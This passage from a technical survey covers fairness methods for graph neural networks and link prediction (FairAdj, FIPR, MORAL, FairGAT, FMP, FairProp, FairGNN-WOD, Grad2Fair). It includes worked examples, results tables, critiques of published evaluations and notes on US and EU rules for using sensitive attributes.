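Counting outcomes per person would miss a preference for links within groups. If a site suggests ten friends to every man and ten to every woman, the counts are equal even if every suggestion is someone of the same gender. Laclau and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that when two groups are the same size and a predictor favours links within each of them, comparing same-group with cross-group pairs always shows at least as much disparity as comparing the members of the two groups.

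Biased links can affect more than friendships. ICLR Blog Track describes a site that shows an advertisement for a software job to people with predicted links to someone who clicked on it. If the predictor links men mostly to men, few women will see the advertisement.

The second difficulty is that the labels are the graph's own edges, which often join nodes from the same group. Li and colleagues measured this segregation in the six graphs they used. In Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers whose topics stand in for a sensitive attribute, two papers on the same topic are about 20 times as likely to be linked as two papers on different topics. The ratio is 1.7 in Oklahoma97, a school social network with gender as the attribute, and 1.2 in UNC28, another school network.

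This means parity lowers a model's score in the usual test on hidden edges, as it did for Fairwalk. About 81% of Cora's edges join papers on the same topic, but only about 18% of all possible pairs share a topic. A predictor that suggests same-topic and different-topic pairs at the same rate must therefore miss many hidden edges, even if its suggestions are good.

### FairAdj: learn new weights for the edges

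FairAdj, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021 along with the dyadic gap, is built on a graph autoencoder. This is a graph neural network that computes an embedding for each node, then scores a pair with the dot product of its two embeddings. Training raises the scores of real edges and lowers those of unlinked pairs. FairAdj also learns how much weight each node gives to each of its neighbours during message passing. It alternates between two stages:

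1. Keep the edge weights fixed, and train the network to predict the graph's edges.
2. Keep the network fixed, and adjust the edge weights to shrink the difference between the average score of same-group pairs and that of cross-group pairs.

FairAdj changes edge weights under two rules. It cannot add an edge, because invented friendships could distort what the network learns, and each node's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. Without these rules, Li and colleagues found that training became numerically unstable. Suppose a node gives a weight of 0.25 to itself and to each of three neighbours, and a fairness step changes these weights to 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. They now sum to 1.10, so FairAdj subtracts 0.025 from each. If this made a weight negative, FairAdj would set it to zero and adjust the others so that the total was still 1.

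Giving more weight to cross-group edges brings the groups' average embeddings closer only up to a point. Suppose one entry of the embedding averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and every node gives a share w of its weight to the other group. After one round of averaging, the group averages are w and 1 − w, so they differ by |1 − 2w|. The difference is 0.8 when w is 0.1, zero when w is 0.5, and 0.8 again when w is 0.9.

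Many nodes have no cross-group edges for FairAdj to strengthen. Chen and colleagues found that about 90% of the neighbourhoods in Cora contain only one group. In a single layer, FairAdj cannot change the mix of groups that such a node receives information from. A second layer can bring in information from the other group only if one of the node's neighbours has links to that group.

The next table shows results on UNC28. The last column is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the share of real same-group links that the model misses and the share of real cross-group links that it misses. Both gaps are in percentage points.

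| Method | Link AUC | Dyadic gap | Gap in missed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph autoencoder | 87.6 | 2.24 | 7.6 |
| node2vec | 87.2 | 2.75 | 12.6 |
| Fairwalk | 87.2 | 2.79 | 12.7 |
| FairAdj, 5 fairness steps per round | 87.0 | 1.53 | 2.8 |
| FairAdj, 20 fairness steps per round | 87.0 | 1.57 | 2.8 |

On UNC28, FairAdj cut the dyadic gap by about a third and the gap in missed links by almost two-thirds, while AUC fell by 0.6 points. Fairwalk, which had made friend recommendations more diverse on Instagram, did not help. UNC28 is an easy test because its links are only mildly segregated. Running 20 fairness steps gave no more fairness than 5 on this graph, although Li and colleagues present the number of steps as the way to trade accuracy for fairness.

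Li and colleagues also compared FairAdj with adversarial training, using the approach of Bose and Hamilton's filters. Adversarial training could reduce the dyadic gap further than FairAdj could, but it lost much more accuracy, and its results varied more between random splits of the data. They explain that adversarial training aims only to make the groups look alike, so it may place two unrelated people from different groups close together. FairAdj mixes the groups along existing friendships, which protects accuracy but limits how far the gap can fall.

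*Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) tested FairAdj on a Facebook graph and found that only 42% of its 1,000 highest-scoring pairs were real links. Oldenburg and colleagues repeated the test and got 94%, so the 42% probably came from a badly configured run. Both teams ran out of memory when running FairAdj on graphs with 30,000 nodes or more. Its fairness stage scores every node against every other, which means 900 million scores for 30,000 nodes.

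*Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) describes FairEGM, from 2022, as a group of three methods that imitate the effect of changing the graph. In tests by Mattos and colleagues, FairEGM had dyadic gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 on four graphs and ran out of memory on the two Pokec graphs. Of its 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, 97% were real links on the Facebook graph but only 60% on the NBA graph.

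### FIPR: measure the distance to the nearest fair model

FairAdj needs a graph neural network because it changes message passing. In *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*, Buyl and De Bie (2021) proposed a penalty that needs only a probability for each possible link. Their method, later called FIPR, finds the fair model closest to the current one and penalises the distance between them.

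Fair here means the stricter kind of link parity described earlier, in which every combination of groups has the same average link probability. FIPR measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models agree and grows as they differ. If a link has probability h under the current model and p under the fair one, the pair contributes

p · ln(p/h) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)),

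and the penalty adds this up over all pairs.

Suppose the model gives every same-group pair a link probability of 0.3 and every cross-group pair 0.1, and there are equally many pairs of each kind. The closest fair model by KL divergence gives every pair the same probability, about 0.18, which is slightly below the midpoint of 0.2. Its odds, 0.22, are the geometric mean of the original odds, 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11.

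In practice, Buyl and De Bie fix the common probability at the current model's average, which simplifies the calculation. In this example, the target is 0.20 instead of 0.18. The penalty is 0.026 for each same-group pair and 0.044 for each cross-group pair, or 0.035 on average. If training halves the gap by moving the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.15, the average penalty falls by more than three-quarters, to 0.008.

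When pairs of one kind don't all have the same link probability, as in real graphs, the closest fair model multiplies the odds of every link of that kind by the same number. In the example, this number is 0.58 for same-group pairs and 2.25 for cross-group pairs. The correction doesn't change the ranking of pairs within each kind, so it keeps what the model has learned about which of them are more likely to link.

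The full training loss is

−log P(observed graph | model) + γ · KL(fair model ‖ model),

with γ = 100 in the experiments. The program finds the closest fair model again before each update. This takes only one multiplier for each combination of groups, so a sample of pairs is enough to estimate them. Without such sampling, the parity penalty made training five to six times slower for two of the embedding models on a network of political blogs.

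FIPR works with both families of embedding because it does not depend on how a model computes its probabilities. Buyl and De Bie added it to four models: CNE, the unsupervised embedding behind DeBayes; plain dot-product embeddings; a graph autoencoder; and a model without embeddings that predicts links only from each node's number of links. The table shows some of their results on the political blogs, with party as the sensitive attribute. The parity gap in the table is the stricter version, not the dyadic gap.

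| Model | Link AUC | Parity gap | Representation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNE | 0.962 | 0.077 | 0.98 |
| CNE with FIPR | 0.882 | 0.010 | 0.77 |
| DeBayes | 0.937 | 0.012 | 0.70 |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.891 | 0.118 | 0.98 |
| Graph autoencoder with FIPR | 0.775 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Compositional filters, strongest penalty | 0.544 | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Number of links only, no FIPR | 0.927 | 0.004 | – |

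FIPR nearly closed the gap in both models, but it lowered AUC by 0.08 for CNE and 0.12 for the autoencoder. The strongest adversarial filters lowered AUC far more, nearly to the level of random guessing. On these blogs, DeBayes had almost the same gap as CNE with FIPR and predicted links better, although Buyl and De Bie conclude that FIPR beats both earlier methods. On film ratings, FIPR cut CNE's gap from 0.046 to 0.013, while DeBayes raised it to 0.062. With the dot-product model and the autoencoder, however, FIPR increased the gap on film ratings by about 0.01.

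Surprisingly, the simplest model, which used only the number of links each blog had, predicted links better than the plain autoencoder and was almost perfectly fair. The test probably favors this model, because the unlinked pairs were drawn at random, and popular blogs appear much more often in real links than in random pairs.

FIPR makes the predicted links fair, but not the embeddings. After the autoencoder was trained with FIPR, a linear probe could still identify a blog's party from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.83.

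A designer can also use FIPR for equal opportunity by averaging only over pairs that are actually linked. Buyl and De Bie argue that this suits groups that differ in how sociable they are, since parity would give every group the same average number of links. On the blogs, it also lowered AUC less than parity did. With the autoencoder, the equal opportunity version cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.346 to 0.014 and the parity gap from 0.118 to 0.014, while AUC fell by 0.026.

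### What the dyadic gap hides

FairAdj minimises the dyadic gap, which can be zero even when one group is badly served. Suppose pairs within group A score 0.9, pairs within group B score 0.1, and cross-group pairs score 0.5, with equally many A–A and B–B pairs. The dyadic gap is zero because within-group pairs also average 0.5, but a member of A has an average score of 0.7 with a random person, and a member of B only 0.3. If the site suggests only pairs that score above 0.6, nobody in B receives a suggestion.

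Mattos and colleagues make this their main objection to the dyadic gap. It has less force against FairAdj when the groups are equally large, because FairAdj computes its fairness loss from plain dot products. As explained earlier, the gap is then zero only if the groups have the same average embedding, which gives all three kinds of pair the same average score. The scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 therefore could not produce a zero gap.

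This protection disappears when the groups differ in size. If 80% of people are in A and 20% in B, dot products could average 0.004 for A–A pairs, 0.0625 for cross-group pairs and 1 for B–B pairs, and the dyadic gap would still be zero. The protection also disappears when a predictor passes the dot product through a sigmoid or uses a more flexible formula.

Buyl and De Bie had proposed a stricter gap before this objection was raised, and it would be 0.8 in the example. They explained in 2021 that they chose it so that a model could not favour one group's internal links over another's. It takes no more computation than the dyadic gap, but researchers still report the dyadic one. In October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar used the dyadic gap for FairProp, which had a near-zero gap on link prediction.

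Even the stricter gap compares only average scores, so it may not reflect who appears at the top of a list. Buyl and De Bie give the example of a model that scores favoured pairs 0.9 and other pairs 0.5. Rescaling the embeddings could change these scores to 0.6 and 0.5, which would shrink the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 but still rank every favoured pair above every other pair. They therefore also used an AUC to measure how well the scores separate one kind of pair from the rest. For the autoencoder on the political blogs, FIPR cut the parity gap by 98%, but the AUC fell only from 0.75 to 0.58, where 0.5 means no separation.

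To cover rankings, Mattos and colleagues borrowed a measure from research on search results, the normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL). For each position k in the list, it compares the mix of A–A, B–B and cross-group pairs in the top k with a target mix. It then averages these differences with weight 1/log₂(k + 1), so the first position counts about three and a half times as much as the tenth. A score of 0 means that the mix matches the target at every position.

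Their evidence against the dyadic gap was flawed. Oldenburg and colleagues found that the published code computed parity from the group of only one person in each pair, and took the target mix from node labels instead of pair types. After correcting both errors, they still confirmed the main claim. When they grouped the lists by the balance of A–A and B–B pairs, the dyadic gap barely differed between sets of lists, while NDKL differed a lot. But they averaged scores only over pairs already at the top of the list, where all scores are high. A gap over all candidate pairs could be more sensitive.

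Mattos and colleagues also argue that fair node embeddings cannot ensure fair links, because a graph neural network can give the same embedding to two people from different groups if their surroundings look the same. Their example does not support this, because if the two people have identical embeddings, a third person has the same score with both, as parity requires. The limitation matters only for methods that must tell the kinds of pair apart to promote one of them.

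### MORAL: one predictor for each kind of pair

Mattos and colleagues propose MORAL, which trains a separate link predictor for each of three kinds of node pair. It then merges the three ranked lists into one, filling each position with the best remaining pair from whichever list brings the merged list's mix of pairs closest to the target.

Suppose the target is 50% A–A, 30% B–B and 20% cross-group pairs. An A–A pair comes first, because A–A is the most common kind, followed by a B–B pair, a cross-group pair and another A–A pair. The first ten positions contain exactly five A–A pairs, three B–B pairs and two cross-group pairs. MORAL only compares pairs within each list, so scores from different predictors don't have to be comparable.

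The table compares the original results with the rerun by Oldenburg and colleagues. Each cell gives NDKL (lower is better), then the share of the top 1,000 pairs that were real links. DetConstSort is an older method that reorders a finished list.

| Method | Facebook, original | Facebook, rerun | NBA, original | NBA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairEGM | 0.09, 97% | not run | 0.07, 60% | not run |
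| FairAdj | 0.10, 42% | 0.02, 94% | 0.11, 50% | 0.04, 52% |
| Fairwalk | 0.06, 96% | 0.02, 92% | 0.06, 55% | 0.03, 53% |
| DetConstSort | 0.15, 0% | 0.02, 97% | 0.09, 21% | 0.01, 75% |
| MORAL | 0.04, 95% | 0.01, 97% | 0.02, 80% | 0.01, 75% |

MORAL was still fairest or tied for fairest on all six graphs in the rerun, but its lead was much smaller. On the NBA graph, DetConstSort matched it on both measures. On the German credit graph, FairAdj had the same NDKL of 0.01, and 99% of its top 1,000 predictions were real links, against 95% for MORAL. MORAL builds its list to minimise nearly the same quantity that NDKL measures, so Oldenburg and colleagues also scored it with a different exposure measure, and it still did best.

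Splitting the training data by kind of pair can leave a predictor with few edges to learn from. On the Credit graph, only 2% of the 96,165 edges join two members of the smaller group, so the predictor for those pairs has fewer than 2,000. With ten groups, the data is split among 55 predictors, one for each kind of pair. On synthetic graphs, Oldenburg and colleagues found that MORAL's accuracy tended to fall as homophily rose, which they attribute to the shortage of training edges. MORAL also requires both people's groups when it makes recommendations, while FIPR requires them only during training.

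The biggest objection is to the target, which Mattos and colleagues set to the mix of links in the existing graph. In the Pokec-z data they used, 5% of friendships cross between groups, so a list with 5% cross-group suggestions counts as fair. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that this target only stops a recommender from making segregation worse and doesn't reduce the segregation already there. The dyadic gap was meant to encourage that reduction. However, a designer who wants more mixing can change the target and set MORAL to produce a list with 20% or 50% cross-group pairs.

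## Can fairness be built into the layers of the network?

A fairness term in the loss affects message passing only indirectly. Each layer still averages over neighbours that mostly belong to the same group, and training has to find weights that undo the effect of this averaging. FairGAT, FMP and FairProp change how the layers average, so that the groups' embeddings become more alike while the network trains on one task. Like the unsupervised methods, they aim for a fair embedding, but they also use the task's labels.

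### FairGAT: a fixed share of attention for the other group

In a graph attention network, training determines how much weight each node gives to each neighbour, and the weights sum to 1. Kose and Shen (2023), in *FairGAT*, fix the total weight α that goes to neighbours from the other group. Suppose a share R₀ of one group and a share R₁ of the other have at least one such neighbour. A round of averaging then multiplies the distance between the groups' average embeddings by

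| 1 − α(R₀ + R₁) |.

If every node has a neighbour in the other group, α = 0.5 makes this factor zero. If only 40% of the nodes in each group do, α would have to be 1.25, which is impossible, so FairGAT uses the largest α the designer allows. The designer sets a limit because a high α discards what a node could learn from its own group.

For the earlier user with eight friends in their own group and two in the other, α = 0.5 gives the two friends in the other group half of the total weight, the same share that Fairwalk gives them in its walks. Unlike Fairwalk, FairGAT learns how to divide each half among the friends in it. FairGAT also normalises the weight matrices, much as NIFTY does, and scales the embeddings down.

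On Pokec-n, with region as the sensitive attribute, FairGAT cut the parity gap of a plain attention network from 2.26 to 0.71 points without losing accuracy. That improvement is uncertain because the plain network's gap had a standard deviation of 2.82, larger than the gap itself. On Pokec-z the gap fell from 3.63 to 2.55, and on Recidivism, the graph of defendants that other papers call Bail, it fell only from 8.08 to 7.39. The attention rule mattered most on Pokec-z, where using the normalisation and scaling without it raised the gap to 5.59. The rule adds almost no computing time.

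### FMP: a parity term inside the smoothing problem

Many message-passing rules are steps towards the solution of an optimisation problem. APPNP, a graph neural network from 2018, is a clear example. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a starting vector, without using the graph. The layers then repeat

H ← (1 − γ) S H + γ H⁰,

where H⁰ contains the starting vectors, S averages over each node and its neighbours, and γ, often 0.1, is the weight of the starting vectors. Each repetition is one step of gradient descent on

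½ γ ‖H − H⁰‖² + ½ (1 − γ) · (squared differences between linked nodes).

The left-hand part keeps each node close to its starting vector, and the right-hand part pulls linked nodes together.

Fair message passing (FMP), from *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023), adds a parity term to this problem. The term is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities for each class, summed over classes and multiplied by a weight λ. Each layer first averages over neighbours and then moves the groups' predictions towards each other. The training loss uses only the labels.

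The parity term isn't convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, which guarantees that any local minimum is the global one. Suppose each group has one member, one with a probability of 0.5 and the other with a score x, which the sigmoid turns into a probability. The gap between the two probabilities is 0 at x = 0 and almost 0.5 at x = 8, so the average is about 0.25. At x = 4, the gap is 0.48. Kariotakis and Konar therefore object that FMP's layers may not approach the best solution. They add that the correction depends on softmax and doesn't extend easily to other tasks.

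The objection about convexity matters less on the graphs that Jiang and colleagues used. With two classes, the term that keeps nodes close to their starting vectors is curved enough to make the whole problem convex whenever λ is below about 2.6 times the size of the smaller group. The smaller group has about 24,000 users in Pokec-z and about 100 players in the NBA graph, and Jiang and colleagues tuned λ only up to 100, so every value they tried was below this limit.

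A bigger problem is that the parity term has little effect on large graphs, because it divides each node's correction by the size of the node's group. With λ = 100, the published formula can move a Pokec-z user's class scores by at most 0.002 per layer, which would change very few decisions. Yet Jiang and colleagues report a parity gap of 0.81 points for FMP on Pokec-z, compared with 3.25 for a GCN. Unless their code scales the correction differently, most of this improvement must come from something else, such as how they tuned the smoothing. They found the gap extremely sensitive to that tuning.

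### FairProp: equal group averages after every step

FairProp, Kariotakis and Konar's method, also starts from APPNP but replaces the penalty with a constraint on the embeddings themselves: every group must have the same average. This constraint is linear, so the problem stays convex and has exactly one solution. After each APPNP step, FairProp corrects every node:

new embedding = embedding + average of all nodes − average of the node's group.

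The table applies this to one entry of the embeddings of four nodes. The overall average is 3, group A averages 2 and group B averages 6.

| Node | Group | Before | Shift | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Both groups now average 3. These are the closest four numbers to the originals that give the groups equal averages, which is why Kariotakis and Konar call the correction a projection. MONET also equalises group averages by projection, but without task labels. In FairProp, the error signal from the labels passes back through every correction, so the starting network learns features that remain useful after the groups' averages become equal. The exact version has no fairness weight to tune, and it takes less computation than averaging over neighbours.

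Kariotakis and Konar chose group averages as the target because of the bounds discussed earlier. They also prove that each step shrinks the embeddings' distance from the best solution to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. FairProp takes ten steps, so with γ = 0.1 the proof guarantees only that at most 35% of the initial distance remains. But the group averages are exactly equal after any number of steps, because the correction comes last.

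FairProp equalises different quantities for different tasks. For link prediction, each node's embedding has 64 entries. For node classification, it has one entry per class, so the layers equalise the groups' average class scores just before the softmax. For regression, it has a single entry, which is the prediction. Only the link-prediction version therefore produces an embedding that another program could plausibly reuse.

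### A tolerance and a penalty on spread

Exact equality can remove information that the task needs, so Kariotakis and Konar also define a looser version with a tolerance δ. Entries where the groups' averages differ by at most δ stay as they are. In the others, the program shifts both groups just far enough to reduce the difference to δ. In the four-node example the difference is 4. With δ = 1, the nodes in A move up by 0.75 and the node in B moves down by 2.25, which gives averages of 2.75 and 3.75.

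With more than two groups, the looser version needs an iterative algorithm and compares each group only with the first, so two other groups could differ by up to 2δ.

In most tests, accuracy and the parity gap hardly changed until the tolerance δ reached about 0.01. Beyond that, the gap grew while accuracy stayed about the same. Accepting some unfairness therefore brought almost no benefit, except on one regression task described below.

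The other addition is a penalty on the spread within groups, which pulls each node towards its group's average at every step. The convergence proof requires the penalty's weight to be below γ/2 times the size of the smallest group. At that limit, with γ = 0.1, each step moves a node in the smallest group 10% of the way to its group's average, and nodes in larger groups less far. The main experiments leave out this penalty, which ruined link prediction at high strengths.

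### Why the correction happens at every step

A single correction after the last step would also make the averages equal, but it would give different embeddings. Suppose four people are linked in a line, two from A and then two from B, and APPNP leaves a difference of 1 between the groups' averages. One final correction moves each person's embedding by 0.5. Correcting at every step, with γ = 0.1 and enough steps to converge, moves the embeddings of the two people at the ends by 0.60 and those of the two in the middle by 0.40. Each APPNP step spreads the earlier corrections along the links, and the corrections for A and B point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the middle.

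Correcting at every step produces the smoothest embedding among all those with equal averages, whereas correcting once takes the smoothest embedding overall and then moves it without regard to the links. Kariotakis and Konar show this on a simulated graph with 40 minority and 240 majority nodes. Minority nodes with many links to the majority moved less, and those deep inside their own group moved more.

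They also argue that a single correction is unfair to small groups because it moves their members further. In the four-node example, the one member of B moves three times as far as the members of A. But FairProp uses the same formula at each step. If every node has the same number of links, the average member of each group ends up moving exactly as far under both schemes, and correcting at every step changes only who moves most within a group. Members of the smaller group therefore still move further on average.

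### Results against the same network without the correction

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with exact equality to plain APPNP, and retested FairGAT and FMP. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

| Graph | APPNP | FairGAT | FMP | FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9%, 3.5 | 79.4%, 1.2 | 81.2%, 3.5 | 80.8%, 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 67.1%, 18.4 | 67.8%, 15.1 | 69.8%, 19.1 | 66.8%, 3.5 |
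| Pokec-z | 67.6%, 5.2 | 69.4%, 2.0 | 65.8%, 3.9 | 67.2%, 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7%, 6.6 | 68.6%, 2.3 | 65.3%, 1.7 | 67.3%, 0.2 |

FairProp removed most of the gap on every graph and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. On Credit, it is about three points more accurate than a model that approves everyone, so the small gap there doesn't come from approving everyone. FMP left the gap on Credit and Recidivism about as large as plain APPNP did, which fits the calculation that FMP's correction is weak.

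These numbers aren't comparable with most of the earlier ones because the sensitive attribute on the two Pokec graphs is gender instead of region, and this Recidivism graph has 6,172 defendants, about a third as many as Bail. A gap of 3.5 points remains on Recidivism because equal average scores don't ensure equal decisions. Kariotakis and Konar leave equal opportunity for future work.

The next table covers the other two tasks. For link prediction, each cell shows AUC followed by the dyadic gap. For regression, each cell shows the average size of the error followed by the difference between the groups' average predictions.

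| Task and graph | APPNP | FairProp |
|---|---|---|
| Links, Cora | 0.908, 0.031 | 0.897, 0.003 |
| Links, Citeseer | 0.885, 0.014 | 0.875, 0.002 |
| Links, PubMed | 0.957, 0.081 | 0.942, 0.003 |
| Credit score, GermanCredit | 0.404, 0.089 | 0.481, 0.000 |
| Profile completion, Pokec-z | 0.199, 0.091 | 0.200, 0.000 |
| Profile completion, Pokec-n | 0.199, 0.152 | 0.199, 0.000 |

The link results are a weak test of social fairness. All three graphs are citation networks, and the "sensitive attribute" is whether the number assigned to a paper's topic in the dataset is odd or even. The groups are therefore arbitrary sets of topics. The results still show that the correction can remove a large difference between groups while lowering AUC by 0.010 to 0.015.

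In regression, the last operation shifts the predictions until the groups' averages match, so the gap is zero. This holds for the whole graph but, as in the earlier bank-branch example, not for every subset. The correction barely raised the error on the Pokec graphs but raised it by 19% on GermanCredit. GermanCredit is also the only case where the tolerance helped, lowering the error from 0.481 to 0.448 but widening the gap.

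### Everyone's group at prediction time

FairProp needs the group of every node in the graph whenever it makes predictions, including nodes that played no part in training, because at each of its ten steps it subtracts a group's average from a person's embedding according to the group the person belongs to. FMP has the same requirement, which Jiang and colleagues list as its limitation. FairGAT has it too, because its attention weights depend on whether two linked people belong to the same group. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* and FairGNN use group membership only in training.

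A bank that used FairProp would therefore have to record each applicant's gender or race and feed it into the score. Two applicants with identical finances and links would get different scores if they belonged to different groups. In a large graph with the same averages as the four-node example, a person whose value is 3 would end at 4 if recorded in A and at 0 if recorded in B. NIFTY trains a network to avoid this kind of change. Applicants would also have a reason to misreport their group. The adjustment could be unlawful in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex. A friend recommender would face fewer legal obstacles, but it would still need to know every member's group.

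Dropping the correction at prediction time would not solve this, because the layers have no trained weights that could store fairness. The starting network learned to work with the correction, and its loss does not penalise a gap that appears without it. Jiang and colleagues present the separation of the correction from the network as an advantage of FMP. This lets an auditor compare predictions before and after the correction to see what the sensitive attribute changed, without retraining.

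The requirement also affects how to read the node classification table. The benchmarks supply the group of every test node, and FairProp, FMP and FairGAT all use it when they predict. A method that learns about groups only from the training nodes has a harder task, so part of FairProp's lead over such methods may come from the extra information.

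## What if the sensitive attribute is unknown?

Unlike FairProp, FMP and FairGAT, most methods need people's groups only during training, but usually for every node.

| Method | How it uses the group | Whose group it needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk, CrossWalk | Reweights the random walk | Every node | Training |
| DeBayes | Counts each node's links to each group for the prior | Every node | Training |
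| MONET | Projects the group out of the embeddings | Every node | Training |
| UGE | Reweights links or penalises gaps in link scores | Every node | Training |
| Compositional filters | Trains adversaries | Every node | Training |
| FairGNN | Trains an estimator that guesses the other nodes' groups | A sample (200 of about 67,000 users on Pokec) | Training |
| FIPR | Penalises gaps between predicted links | Both people in each sampled pair | Training |
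| NIFTY | Flips the group to make altered copies | Every node | Training and prediction |
| MORAL | Trains one predictor for each kind of pair | Both people in each pair | Training and prediction |
| FairGAT, FMP, FairProp | Corrects the averaging inside the layers | Every node | Training and prediction |

Needing the group only in training is less of an advantage for random-walk embeddings than for graph neural networks. DeepWalk stores one vector per node, so a new member has no embedding until someone runs new walks, and Fairwalk needs the member's group for those walks. A trained graph neural network can usually compute a new member's embedding from their features and links, but it can lose this advantage if it uses a fairness method designed for random walks. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* applied Fairwalk's edge weights to the message passing of graph neural networks, which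 would presumably then need the groups at prediction time too.

### Why the attribute is missing, and what the law allows

People often withhold the attribute. *FairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) gives the example of women who leave their gender off a job profile because men dominate software engineering. It also cites US lending rules that require creditors to treat applicants fairly without asking for their race, religion, nationality or sex.

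The US duty to avoid unequal outcomes has since weakened. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed every reference to "disparate impact" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another, a kind of harm that a parity gap can reveal. The change took effect on 21 July 2026 and gives lenders less legal reason to measure the gap, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading.

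Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act let providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, process "special categories" of personal data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and region are not among them, so ordinary data protection rules apply to those attributes.

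The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. A social network could therefore rely on it for a friend recommender if the bias was likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The conditions remain strict:

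- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data, secures it and restricts access.
- It does not pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The duties for high-risk systems now start in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

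The deletion rule suits methods that use the attribute only in training, but it is hard to reconcile with methods such as FairProp. The first condition also seems to forbid using the attribute to correct the bias if the provider can do so without it.

### Estimating the missing groups

One option is to estimate the attribute, as the Fairwalk paper did from profile photos and FairGNN does from a few users whose attribute is known. Even mostly correct estimates can completely hide a disparity. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, a parity gap of 20 percentage points. An estimator classifies 180 of the 200 applicants correctly, but its 20 mistakes are all approved members of A whom it assigns to B. The estimated group A then has 80 people and 40 approvals, and the estimated group B has 120 people and 60 approvals. Both approval rates are 50%, so the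 measured gap is zero.

Correcting for a guessed attribute can also make a model less fair. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Fairwos, which infers the missing attribute and then corrects for it. Its parity gap was larger than the plain network's in at least three of eight tests. On Pokec-z with GIN, another common graph network design, the gap was 6.46 points with Fairwos and 3.57 without it.

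FairGNN-WOD can be trained without any known groups. It starts with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and learns to rebuild the data from it. The autoencoder compresses each node's features and links into a code Z, derives a binary group S from Z, and uses S to rebuild the links and features. A penalty keeps Z independent of the label so that the network does not, for example, infer an applicant's race from whether the bank approved the loan.

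The autoencoder then stays fixed while a graph neural network learns the task. As in FairSAD, the embedding has several channels. A classifier finds the channel that reveals the inferred group, a trained mask hides the group there, and FairGNN's covariance penalty limits the gap in predictions. If the autoencoder were not fixed, training could shrink the gap by moving people between groups, as in the bank example.

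This approach assumes that the sensitive attribute is the main division behind the links and features. That is plausible for region on Pokec-z, because of its strong homophily, but nothing in the autoencoder's training ensures that it finds region instead of, say, student status. The penalty on Z also pushes the network away from the true groups when they are correlated with the label, for example when 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans.

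The next table compares FairGNN-WOD with a GCN and with the fairest of four methods adapted from other kinds of data. Each cell gives accuracy for Credit or AUC for Pokec, followed by the parity gap in points.

| Graph | GCN | Fairest adapted method | FairGNN-WOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.1, 11.7 | 73.5, 6.7 | 75.4, 3.6 |
| Pokec-z | 69.9, 7.5 | 69.0, 3.2 | 70.3, 2.8 |
| Pokec-n | 68.9, 8.4 | 67.5, 4.2 | 69.1, 2.8 |

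The Credit result is weak evidence, because FairGNN-WOD's accuracy and F1 imply that it, like FairVGNN, approved nearly everyone. The Pokec results are better evidence, though FairGNN-WOD's lead over the adapted method on Pokec-z is smaller than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to inferred groups that closely match the real ones, but they do not report how often the groups match in their experiments.

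### Using the network's mistakes

Grad2Fair, from July 2026, avoids estimating groups. It uses the gradient of a node's loss with respect to its features, which measures how strongly small changes in the features would change the loss. On seven synthetic graphs with increasing bias, the difference between the groups' average gradients among misclassified nodes rose with the parity gap (a correlation of 0.93). The method works as follows:

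1. Train a network normally for 50 or 100 passes, then only on the half of the training nodes with the most confident predictions. This should exaggerate any shortcut the network has learned, such as guessing a job from a region.
2. Find the training nodes that this network misclassifies, and rescale the sizes of their gradients to run from 0 to 1.
3. Train a new network in which each misclassified node has weight 1 + λk, where k is its rescaled gradient, and every other node has weight 1.

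With λ = 10, a misclassified node with k = 0.5 counts six times as much as a correctly classified one. In logistic regression, the gradient's size is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. Grad2Fair therefore probably works mostly by giving more weight to confident mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues prove that weighted training narrows the difference between the groups' losses under three assumptions. The most confident predictions must come almost entirely from the majority group, the minority must receive larger weights, and weighted training must reduce the minority's loss faster than the majority's. The last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The proof also covers only losses, so a parity gap in decisions could remain.

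The table shows some of the results, with accuracy first and then the parity gap.

| Graph and network | Without correction | Grad2Fair |
|---|---|---|
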